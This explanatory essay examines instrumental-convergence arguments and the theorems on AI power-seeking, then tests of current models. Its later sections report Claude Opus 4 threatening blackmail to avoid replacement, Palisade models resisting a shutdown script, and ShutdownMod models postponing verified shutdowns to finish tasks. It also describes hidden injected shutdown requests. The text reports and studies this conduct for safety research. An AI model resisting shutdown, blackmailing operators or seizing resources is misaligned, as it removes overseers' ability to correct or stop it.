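Resources give an agent new options, in addition to those it keeps by staying in operation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model of resource use that divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. The agent's goal assigns a value to each region's final state, and the total is the sum of these values. An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it spends there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more.

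Some plans pay for themselves. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels later return more than they cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a cheap lunch, and they prove three things about it:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and can get a cheap lunch there using only what its best strategy leaves spare, then at least one best strategy takes resources from that region. In this model extra resources never do any harm.
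- If those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best strategy takes resources from the region.
- The same is true when the agent cares about the region a little, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

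Suppose the paperclip AI has a factory region that starts as 0000, next to a forest region of four unburned bits that it is indifferent to. If it leaves the forest alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the forest, it can flip all four. If the Riemann AI has a computing region that also starts as 0000, it will burn the same forest for the same reason, but it will use the energy to build something completely different.

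Caring about the forest changes the paperclip AI's choice only if it cares enough. In the general model, the AI could also place a value on an untouched forest. If that value is 1, leaving the forest alone scores 2 + 1 = 3, and burning it still scores higher, at 4. If the value is 3, leaving it alone scores 5 and the forest survives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to people living in a region that an AI doesn't care about. They say that anyone arguing that a powerful AI would leave these people alone has to show that it would gain less from their resources than it would use to take them. They find this implausible for Earth, where each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

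That comparison has to include every other way of getting the resources. The Arbital entry on instrumental convergence warns against the common shortcut of concluding that most goals favor an action because it beats doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is better than no ticket for someone who needs to get there, but hardly anyone would buy it if another seller charged $400. The judge can catch this error by looking for a single alternative that serves most of the same goals and uses fewer resources.

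Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model effectively knows everything about how the world works, always finds the best plan, and stands outside the universe it acts on. They are confident that a powerful AI approximating this agent would strip the same regions if it could work out how, but the model can't be used to predict when a less capable AI would start.

### Whether more capable AIs act more alike

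If most goals share a best first step, AIs should behave more alike as they get better at finding it. The Arbital entry gives the example of chess, where two powerful engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different answers. The entry gives no data, but a calculation shows how the effect would work.

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, of which only one wins, and a weak engine finds the winning move 30% of the time and otherwise plays one of the other 29 at random. Two such engines, working independently, play the same move with probability 0.3² + 0.7²/29, or about 11%. If both find the winning move 95% of the time, they play the same move about 90% of the time. Better engines agree more often because there is only one winning move but many ways to miss it.

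Chess engines all share the final goal of winning, though. For AIs with different goals, the comparison works only where those goals call for the same means. The Arbital entry suggests energy transport as an example. Making diamonds and making paperclips lead to very different end states, but the most efficient way to carry power to the machines would probably be much the same. In the example with three projects, two perfect planners with randomly drawn goals make the same first choice with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, while two AIs that toss coins agree 50% of the time. At the second choice, perfect planners and AIs that pick at random both agree a third of the time, so greater skill raises agreement only on the shared step. With a hundred projects, perfect planners agree 98% of the time at the first choice and 1% at the second.

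Greater skill can even make AIs less alike at first. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't get out of the first room. Changing the rewards for the items wouldn't have helped, so DQN agents with different goals would all have stayed there. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will stay or leave depending on whether keys or swords are worth more. A stronger algorithm, such as Go-Explore, can reach much more of the temple. Most of the collections of items it could gather are then outside the first room, so most goals favor leaving.

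Turner and Tadepalli expect this pattern to be general. They suggest that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to more outcomes, and that more retargetable agents will make "increasingly similar instrumental decisions". They call the link between impressiveness and retargetability speculative, and their analysis of the game is only partly formal. If they are right, though, a weak AI that never gathers resources shouldn't reassure a judge much, because it may just lack the ability, like an agent stuck in the game's first room.

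The claim fails if several strategies are equally good. If ten of the 30 chess moves win equally well, two perfect engines that choose among them at random agree only 10% of the time, slightly less than the weak engines did when only one move won. Similarly, suppose the paperclip AI has a forest of eight bits instead of four but still needs only four units of energy. There are 70 ways to choose which four bits to burn, and burning all eight would work just as well. Two perfect copies of this AI could therefore treat the forest quite differently.

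How much such a tie matters depends on what the judge wants to know. All 70 of those plans burn half the forest, so a judge worried about the forest can predict the damage without knowing which bits will burn. A tie matters more when it is between taking resources and leaving them alone. An AI that already has all the energy it can use has no reason to take more. Only the weakest of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results applies to it, which is that at least one best strategy takes the extra resources, though another may not.

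Many ties between options are only approximate, and a small difference, such as one part of the forest being closer, is enough to break them. A more capable AI is more likely to notice the difference, so near-ties tend to disappear as capability grows. When a tie is exact, an AI still has to choose, and it may do so out of habit. Language models that all answer "oak" when asked to name a tree might well make the same choice as each other in other ties too.

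### From the theorems to trained models

The theorems count goals, or reward functions, that somebody could write down, so a result about most reward functions is not yet a result about most trained models. Turner has become more cautious about applying the theorems to trained models. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some behavior during training, and each reward adjusts the model so that similar behavior becomes more likely. Turner argued in 2022 that the resulting model need not be trying to get reward. A model rewarded for good summaries may just have learned to write good summaries. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli give the same caution and explain that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals.

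A critic of the original theory argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would need infinite computing power. The critic said that such a policy is different from skill, so studying it could mislead people about real agents. Turner disagreed at the time, replying that simplified models are a sensible place to start, but he has since written that the critic was right and that not listening was a serious error. He now also says that both papers mistakenly treat reward as what a trained agent pursues, the 2019 paper strongly and the 2022 paper less so.

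Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, and he still thinks the later theorems are informative about decision-makers that choose plans for their consequences, such as how many diamonds or paperclips each plan would produce. It remains uncertain whether training produces decision-makers of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that a highly capable model might come to pursue goals of its own, and that different rewards in training would give it different goals. If so, the counting argument would apply to the training process as a whole. But a model that mostly imitates people doesn't choose among outcomes by their value, so nobody can redirect it just by assigning new values to them.

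Turner has pointed out that researchers can use simulated environments to test whether a training process is retargetable in the sense the theorem requires. The test again changes the goal, but through the training reward instead of a prompt. The process is retargetable if changing which outcome is rewarded shifts the trained behavior toward the new outcome.

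## Checking whether the argument applies to a given set of goals

Anyone checking whether the argument applies is looking at a few particular AIs, whose goals may be unusual among the goals the theorems cover. Two AIs could both benefit from having more power and still not try to get it, because trying would leave them worse off.

### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals are useful to many agents, and infers that many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the premise Goal Realization and the conclusion Goal Pursuit, and argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes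 a similar point about becoming a billionaire. The wealth might help him, but he values it less than the time it would take to get, and he might fail.

Arguments about catastrophe need the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people work for wages, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, showing that an AI would want more computers doesn't show that it would want all of them. The power-seeking theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, because an AI that only wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the theorems' sense, by getting into a good position to save them.

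### The cost test

The value of having control differs from the value of trying to get it, because an attempt can fail. If an AI values a failed attempt at 0 and a successful one at 1, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth p on average. An AI that values going along with the people who run it at 0.9 should therefore try only if p is above 0.9, while an AI that values going along at 0.1 should try if p is above 0.1.

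More generally, if going along is worth g, success is worth w and failure is worth f, with w greater than f, a bid pays when

p > (g − f) / (w − f)

| Going along | Successful bid | Failed bid | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | Above 90% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Above 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | Above 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | Above 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

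In the third row, people respond to a failed bid with a mild penalty, so the AI has little to lose. In the last two rows, the AI dislikes what it would have to do to win. If it dislikes this enough, it would rather not try, even if it were sure to succeed.

The test also shows how AIs can agree that power is useful and still behave differently. For example, a hundred AIs might all value success at 1 and failure at 0, while the values they place on going along are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a bid for power has a 10% chance of success, about ten of them will try. At 50%, about half will, and at 99%, nearly all will. Differences in behavior that a judge sees while the AIs are weak could therefore disappear as they become stronger, even if their goals stay the same.

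Defenders of convergence have told Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources and technology at much lower cost than people do. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about its desires. This reply is fair for g, w and f, which depend on the AI's goals, but it doesn't apply to p, which depends largely on the AI's abilities and on how well people can resist.

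The answer can change if the judge leaves out an easier option, as with the plane ticket to San Francisco. If the AI in the second row could get 0.6 by asking for more computers, it would prefer a bid only if the chance of success were above 60%. The numbers are guesses about an AI's values, so a conclusion that holds for 0.3 but not for 0.4 isn't very reliable.

### What AIs with random goals would do

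A judge who knows nothing about an AI's goals can treat them as a random draw. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, setting aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it want to do that task. He represents an AI's desires by giving a number to each complete way the world could go, including what the AI itself does. Before the draw, every world has the same expected value, and its actual value is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that. Each world's value is also independent of the others.

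Under these assumptions, an AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off choice. It follows that no single act can be best for more than half of all goals. Some acts are still likelier than others to be the best of several, and Gallow derives three such biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An AI judges an uncertain act by averaging over its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be middling. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others are coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own. If the values follow a normal distribution, the certain act is best 37% of the time and each coin toss 32%.
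- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an AI can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or take on new desires that will make it choose *a*. It can end up with *a* or *b* and its old desires, or with *a* and new ones. If each of these three results is equally likely to be the best, the AI keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.
- **Keeping choices open.** Each day an AI can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the first is the best for only a tenth of goals, so the AI waits 90% of the time.

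The 90% in the prize game is a large effect, but Gallow argues that it has little to do with survival or resources. He imagines an AI that can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise lets it choose again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an AI with random desires will probably play roulette.

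He finds no general bias toward gathering resources, improving technology or becoming smarter. An AI can't foresee what it would choose after becoming smarter, so becoming smarter may leave more to chance. Removing humans might make the future more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded. Removing them might also leave the AI with fewer decisions to make, since dealing with other agents tends to require decisions.

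Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

### Whole plans and first steps

Some agents choose a complete contingency plan at the start and stick to it. Gallow's result for one-off choices then applies to plans, so for any two plans, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. This does not by itself refute instrumental convergence, because most of the best plans can still share a first step, as a commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper pointed out.

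In the earlier choice between "stop" and "go on", an AI with three projects has four plans, and three of them begin with going on. Each plan beats any other for half of all goals, but going on is the best first step for three-quarters of goals. Someone predicting the first step should group the plans by how they begin and add up the share of goals for which each group contains the best plan, because comparing the plans in pairs hides the convergence.

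Earlier in the same exchange, Gallow had acknowledged that plans starting with gaining power may be more numerous. But he added that their results may be harder to predict, and said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the commenter's example.

### Whether similar worlds have similar values

Other commenters objected to the assumption that one world's value carries no information about another's. Under real goals, similar worlds have similar value, so an AI that is pleased with a million paperclips will be about as pleased with a million and one.

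Checking a specific set of goals can show whether better technology is a convergent goal for them. Suppose an AI has to move a marker along a line, starting at 0. On the first day it either upgrades its tools or keeps the old ones. On each of the next 19 days it moves the marker left, right or not at all. The old tools move it 1 unit at a time, and the new ones 10. The AI's goal is to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. Upgrading is better for 162 of the 201 targets (about 81%), keeping the old tools is better for 36, and the choice makes no difference for the other three.

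If every complete sequence of moves instead has its own unrelated random value, upgrading is best only half the time, because the two first steps lead to the same number of sequences. Upgrading still lets the AI reach distant places, but its goals no longer have anything to do with distance.

Gallow's closest reply in the discussion was to a different commenter, who doubted that his models matched reality. He said he had chosen the most natural probability distribution over desires, and that a critic should say which one to use instead. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't make the assumption of unrelated values more realistic. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one AI training produces, and that it's far from obvious that this distribution leads to the dangers Bostrom describes.

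Similarity between outcomes can also weaken the case for convergence. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an AI can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. A defender could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AIs harmless. Or the defender could say that a clever AI would see all the dream states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to whether the AI would accept shutdown either. As with the red and blue paperclips, anyone judging the argument has to know which outcomes differ in value under the AI's goals before counting them.

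Thorstad also doubts that all the goals in such a count are realistic possibilities. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to write down a goal with those numbers swapped doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swaps that favor crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

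The same dispute arises over what an AI does in situations it never met in training. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that does well in the training situations, whatever it implies elsewhere. They concluded that an AI could face new situations in which it would very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that AIs generalize from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. He grants that present training may include few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that adding more of both could make AIs safer. An AI's good behavior around snakes is therefore only weak evidence of how it would respond to a shutdown request.

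### When power depends on the goal

Tarsney says the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its environment, and he defends part of the convergence thesis in a more general setting. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and it cares about the final outcome. Its goals are drawn at random, in a way that favors no outcome and rules out no goal. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants.

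Suppose an AI can take over either a steel mill or an observatory. The steel mill is more useful to an AI that makes paperclips, and the observatory to one that maps the stars. Neither option is more powerful for every goal, so we can't predict the AI's choice by assuming it will take the more powerful one. Someone judging the argument can spot this problem by ranking the options for two very different goals and checking whether the order changes.

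The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If an AI could bring about any final outcome from some position, that position would be at least as good as any other for every goal, so the judge wouldn't need to know whether the AI wanted clips or star maps. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting behavior in the case people fear most, although the cost test still applies to the attempt. This reasoning also assumes that the AI cares only about the final outcome. An AI that wants a world in which it never took control can't get one by taking control, and Gallow allows that an AI calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation.

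Another gap concerns what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Putting up an umbrella, for example, promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says that Bostrom's argument therefore needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Some accounts of promotion are based on probability and others on how well an action fits a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion.

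Under the probability account, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 50% chance of filling an order if it does nothing, 70% if it seizes a steel mill and 90% if it asks the owner for steel. Seizing the mill promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but hinders it compared with asking. Sharadin doesn't rule out that some other account of promotion would support the argument. Someone assessing an AI can often avoid the dispute by comparing all the available plans directly, as in the cost test, but that requires knowledge of the particular AI and its situation, so it doesn't support a claim about almost all goals.

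Sharadin also points out that philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning to reach much friendlier conclusions. On one reading, Immanuel Kant argued that because people's abilities are limited, they will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so they all have reason to want a world where people help one another. An AI that can manage without help lacks that reason, so its cooperation may also depend on how powerful it is.

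### Bounded, short-term and constrained goals

Some kinds of goals give an AI much less reason to seek power, but most of them have a weak point that the judge should test.

A bounded goal is one that an AI can finish, such as making a thousand paperclips. An AI with this goal has little use for a second factory. A defender of convergence can reply that the AI is never quite certain it has counted correctly, so it could always use more resources to check. Suppose it is 99% sure that it has finished, and it considers seizing control to get those resources. If it would lose the clips by failing, it needs a chance of success above 99%. But if the clips are already safe with the customer, it loses nothing if the bid fails, so any chance of success is enough. A limit on the number of clips therefore doesn't protect people unless the AI also has something to lose, or minds the effort or the harm.

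An AI with a short-term goal has less time to benefit from gaining power. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would delay the milk, but the AI still has a reason to avoid being shut down on the way to the store. A very fast AI could do a lot before even a short deadline, so the judge should compare the deadline with the time the AI would need to gain useful power, rather than with a human working day.

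An AI could also have a goal tied to a role, such as doing the filing that a manager asks for. Taking over the company wouldn't serve this goal, because there would no longer be a manager to ask. Whether the AI has a reason to resist being replaced depends on the exact goal. An AI that wants the company to have a good clerk can accept a better replacement, while one that wants to be the clerk itself has a reason to resist. The two would do identical filing until somebody proposed to replace them, so a test should include such a proposal.

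An AI may also be averse to certain means, as Thorstad is to robbing banks. This fits Omohundro's version of the thesis, since he expected his drives to appear only where nothing explicitly counteracted them. But an aversion may cover too little. An AI that refuses to steal might still buy every power station legally. Tarsney describes a broader worry that if agents with most goals seek power by default, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they deploy an AI, that training has removed the tendency. He is unsure how hard this will be.

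Real AIs may have several goals, and their behavior then depends on how they weight them. Suppose an AI gains 1 for each paperclip and loses a million if it disempowers humanity. It would disempower humanity for two million extra paperclips but not for 900,000. The penalty would therefore deter it if it could only use a small factory, but not if it could use a whole planet. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping, and distinguishes it from catastrophic underweighting, in which the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment from the start. The judge can test for swamping by multiplying how much of the goal is at stake and checking whether the AI's choice changes.

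Thorstad thinks advanced AIs are unlikely to be so badly misaligned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to run medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it and said its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understands what people mean by such an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable AI would do, because what models say they value can differ widely from what they choose.

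### Goals that concern shutdown

Shutdown needs a closer look because an AI's goals can refer to it directly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. In Thorstad's summary, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

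Suppose an AI values running at 0.8 and being off at 0.3. The chance that its shutdown button is pressed is 10% if it interferes with the button, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. The expected values of these options are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35, so it interferes. If the values of running and being off were swapped, it would try to press the button. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the AI doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

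Thorstad replies that being asked to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose an AI values running safely at 1, being off at 0 and causing a catastrophe at −20. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, running is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so it prefers to keep running. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 10%, running is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it prefers to stop. An AI that respects people's wishes has a further reason to stop, because it cares whether it disobeys.

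This reply depends on the AI's goals. A catastrophe for people may not reduce the number of clips the paperclip AI makes, so it learns from a request only that somebody is about to press the button. An AI that trusts its own judgment over the operators' may not raise its estimate enough to stop. Thorstad accepts that a defender could fill the gap by arguing that AIs will care little about human preferences or be badly confused about them. He says that these assumptions need their own defense, and that the difficulty of making an AI always do what people want isn't enough to support them. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants either but is no threat to his life.

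Another approach is to give the AI incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. If it regarded two options as equally good, adding a small bonus to one would make it prefer that one, but with incomplete preferences it may still have no preference. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five if both lives last an hour, but has no preference between a short life with five coins and a long life with ten. It is meant to choose between lengths at random.

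The experiments used simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Neutrality was measured by the entropy of the game's length, and the trained agents scored close to the maximum. The agents also collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, so removing the desire for a longer life didn't remove the desire for resources.

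Thorstad objects that this neutrality reduces performance. If the short game yields one coin and the long game a hundred, an agent that always extends the game gets a hundred, while a perfectly neutral one averages 50.5. People will sometimes want an AI to keep working because it can do more good that way. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and argues that people should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting that loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness isn't the ordinary one.

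An AI could instead want to be shut down. Gallow mentions one whose only goal is to end its own existence and which can do so immediately, so it has no reason to preserve itself. But Thornley's theorem implies that an AI like this will try to get its shutdown button pressed. That would be convenient if the operators also wanted it off, but a nuisance otherwise. If they refused, the AI might have a reason to gather resources after all.

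### Comparing the types of goal

The table gives the behavior that each type of goal favors, assuming that the AI plans well and has no other goals that matter.

| Type of goal | Seeks resources | Resists shutdown | Preserves its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended and long-term: as many paperclips as possible | Yes, while the gain outweighs the cost and risk | Yes, unless something else would do the work as well | Usually |
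| Bounded: a thousand paperclips | Enough to finish and to check | Until it has finished | Until it has finished |
| Short-term: milk as soon as possible | Only what helps before the deadline | Only if shutdown would come too soon | Only until the deadline |
| Tied to a role: the filing a manager asks for | What the role calls for | No, unless it wants to hold the role itself | Only while it has the role |
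| Averse to certain means | Yes, by means it accepts | Yes, by means it accepts | Usually, including the aversion |
| Incomplete preferences about length of life | Yes, within the time it has | Not in order to live longer | Depends on the rest of its goals |
| Favorable to shutdown | Only if it needs them to get shut down | No, and it may seek shutdown | Until it is off |

Even goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, has exceptions. He describes an AI that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button changes its goal to pressing the other one. The AI serves its present goal by pressing the left button, even though doing so replaces that goal.

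For someone relying on variety, the mix of goal types matters more than the number of goals. A paperclip AI, a Riemann AI and a star-mapping AI that all want as much as possible belong in the top row, and the argument predicts that all three will resist shutdown. Three AIs that all make paperclips could respond to a shutdown request in three different ways if one has an open-ended goal, another wanted only a thousand paperclips and has made them, and a third wants to be shut down. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic AIs because systems that can carry out complex plans on their own could be enormously valuable. If that leads most developers to build AIs with long-term, open-ended goals, nearly all AIs could fall in one row even if the products varied widely.

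It can be hard to tell which row an AI belongs in from its ordinary work. For example, a paperclip AI whose goal is bounded at a thousand clips behaves like one with an open-ended goal until it reaches the thousand. To tell them apart, the judge should offer both more steel after that.

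## Testing today's AI models for shared strategies

Researchers can't yet test the powerful AIs that the theorems describe, but they can observe what current models do when someone tries to stop them or when a task is hard to finish by permitted means. A good test gives one model different goals, then gives other models the same goals to check whether the behavior is peculiar to the first.

### What a full test looks like

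Suppose researchers give two models three jobs: planning a paperclip factory, proving a theorem, and tidying up after the proof is complete and delivered. During each job they ask the model to shut down, and they count how often it carries on instead. These numbers are invented:

| | Paperclips, unfinished | Proof, unfinished | Proof, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A carries on | 40% | 38% | 5% |
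| Model B carries on | 12% | 13% | 4% |

Each model carries on about as often for the paperclips as for the proof, and rarely carries on once the proof is finished, as instrumental convergence predicts. The models still differ by 28 percentage points in how often they carry on for the paperclips. Replacing model A with model B would reduce the number of refusals, but the remaining ones would probably have the same cause.

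Most of the well-known tests run many models on one task, which fills in a single column. Such a test would report 40% and 12% without showing whether the unfinished work affected either figure. A study that runs one model on many tasks fills in a single row, and its result might not apply to any other model.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known scenario comes from Anthropic. Its testers gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report that the model would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

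In June 2025 Anthropic published a wider study of 16 models and stressed that the problem wasn't unique to its own models. In such a scenario, the threat of replacement or a conflict between the AI's goal and the company's plans could lead to harm, and the study looked at cases with and without each. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions either to achieve their goals or to stay in operation.

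Models from competing developers can adopt the same harmful strategy, so buying from several developers may not prevent such behavior. This is weaker evidence that different goals lead to the same strategies, because the models all read similar stories, in which a damaging secret appears next to a deadline, and may have been imitating thrillers. The scenario also leaves few alternatives, so it shows what models can do under pressure, not how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

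### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

In 2025 the research group Palisade used a simpler test, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

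When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He reports that a team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to ask for the next problem as usual, and the resistance disappeared. The resistance also disappeared when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this,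 so the better explanation for the original resistance is that the models were trying to finish the task.

In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs training in AI safety, a participant repeated both versions with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample, and in none of 100 runs with the clarified wording. The second result rules out frequent resistance but not rare resistance, because a model that resisted 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

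A model that blocks a shutdown script to finish its math problems has the same kind of reason as Omohundro's chess robot, though for a much shorter task. So the objection that the models were only finishing a task doesn't count against instrumental convergence. The rewording does show that most of these models gave a clear instruction about shutdown more weight than the task.

If a model resists shutdown because of its current task, operators can change the task or the instructions, but if it has a desire to survive that persists across tasks, they would have to change the model. Even in the first case, giving AIs different tasks may not make them behave differently. A company could run a hundred AIs on a hundred different tasks under the same vague instruction, and every one would have the same reason to ignore a shutdown notice.

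How much the models differ depends on the version of the test. Thorstad says that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the reworded instructions, but three models resisted nearly every time without them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that the gaps between developers' models show that resistance comes from particular training choices and isn't inherent in language models. That may well be right about the rates, but the models could still share a reason to carry on and differ in how much weight training has taught them to give an instruction to stop. Similarly, the AIs in the cost test all valued success equally but differed in what they would give up for it. Palisade changed the wording and the model but kept the math problems, so its results can't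 separate these explanations.

### The same requests to seven newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on many more tasks. The researchers used recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer work, cutting each one off partway and inserting a request to stop. The model under test had to respond as if the work so far were its own. It could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten places to cut each recording gave 63,000 tests.

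When the signature check was available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Models differed most on the command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran two versions without the check, one with the shutdown request sent as plain text and one with it hidden in a file or search result that the agent read while working. A careful agent should ignore a request hidden this way.

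| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

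Claude Fable 5 looks fairly resistant in the middle column but perfectly obedient in the one before it, and it stopped for only one of the hidden requests. The simplest explanation is that it is cautious about instructions it can't verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when it should, but it usually stopped for the hidden requests too. A judge who saw only the middle column could mistake this difference in caution for a difference in motivation to keep running.

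Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so distrust doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check. When the models gave reasons, they often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 once confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix. Another time, it was told to stop because its budget was almost gone, and it treated this as a reason to work faster. These are only the models' own explanations, and they gave none for about half of the failures on the software repairs.

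Some results resemble the difference between finished and unfinished work in the invented test. One of the six requests said that the team had canceled the task and would not use the changes, so carrying on would achieve nothing. In all three kinds of work, the models failed to stop least often after this request. In the developer sessions, they failed to stop 0.3% of the time after a cancellation and 2.7% of the time after a plain request to stop. This fits the idea that they carry on for the sake of the task. But the requests also differed in wording, and in the runs without a signature check, the models failed to stop least often after a different request, from a human overseer.

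The amount of work left had no consistent effect on failure rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on software repairs rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, and across the models, claims to be nearly finished became more common toward the end. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. A judge testing each model only at the halfway point would have missed both trends.

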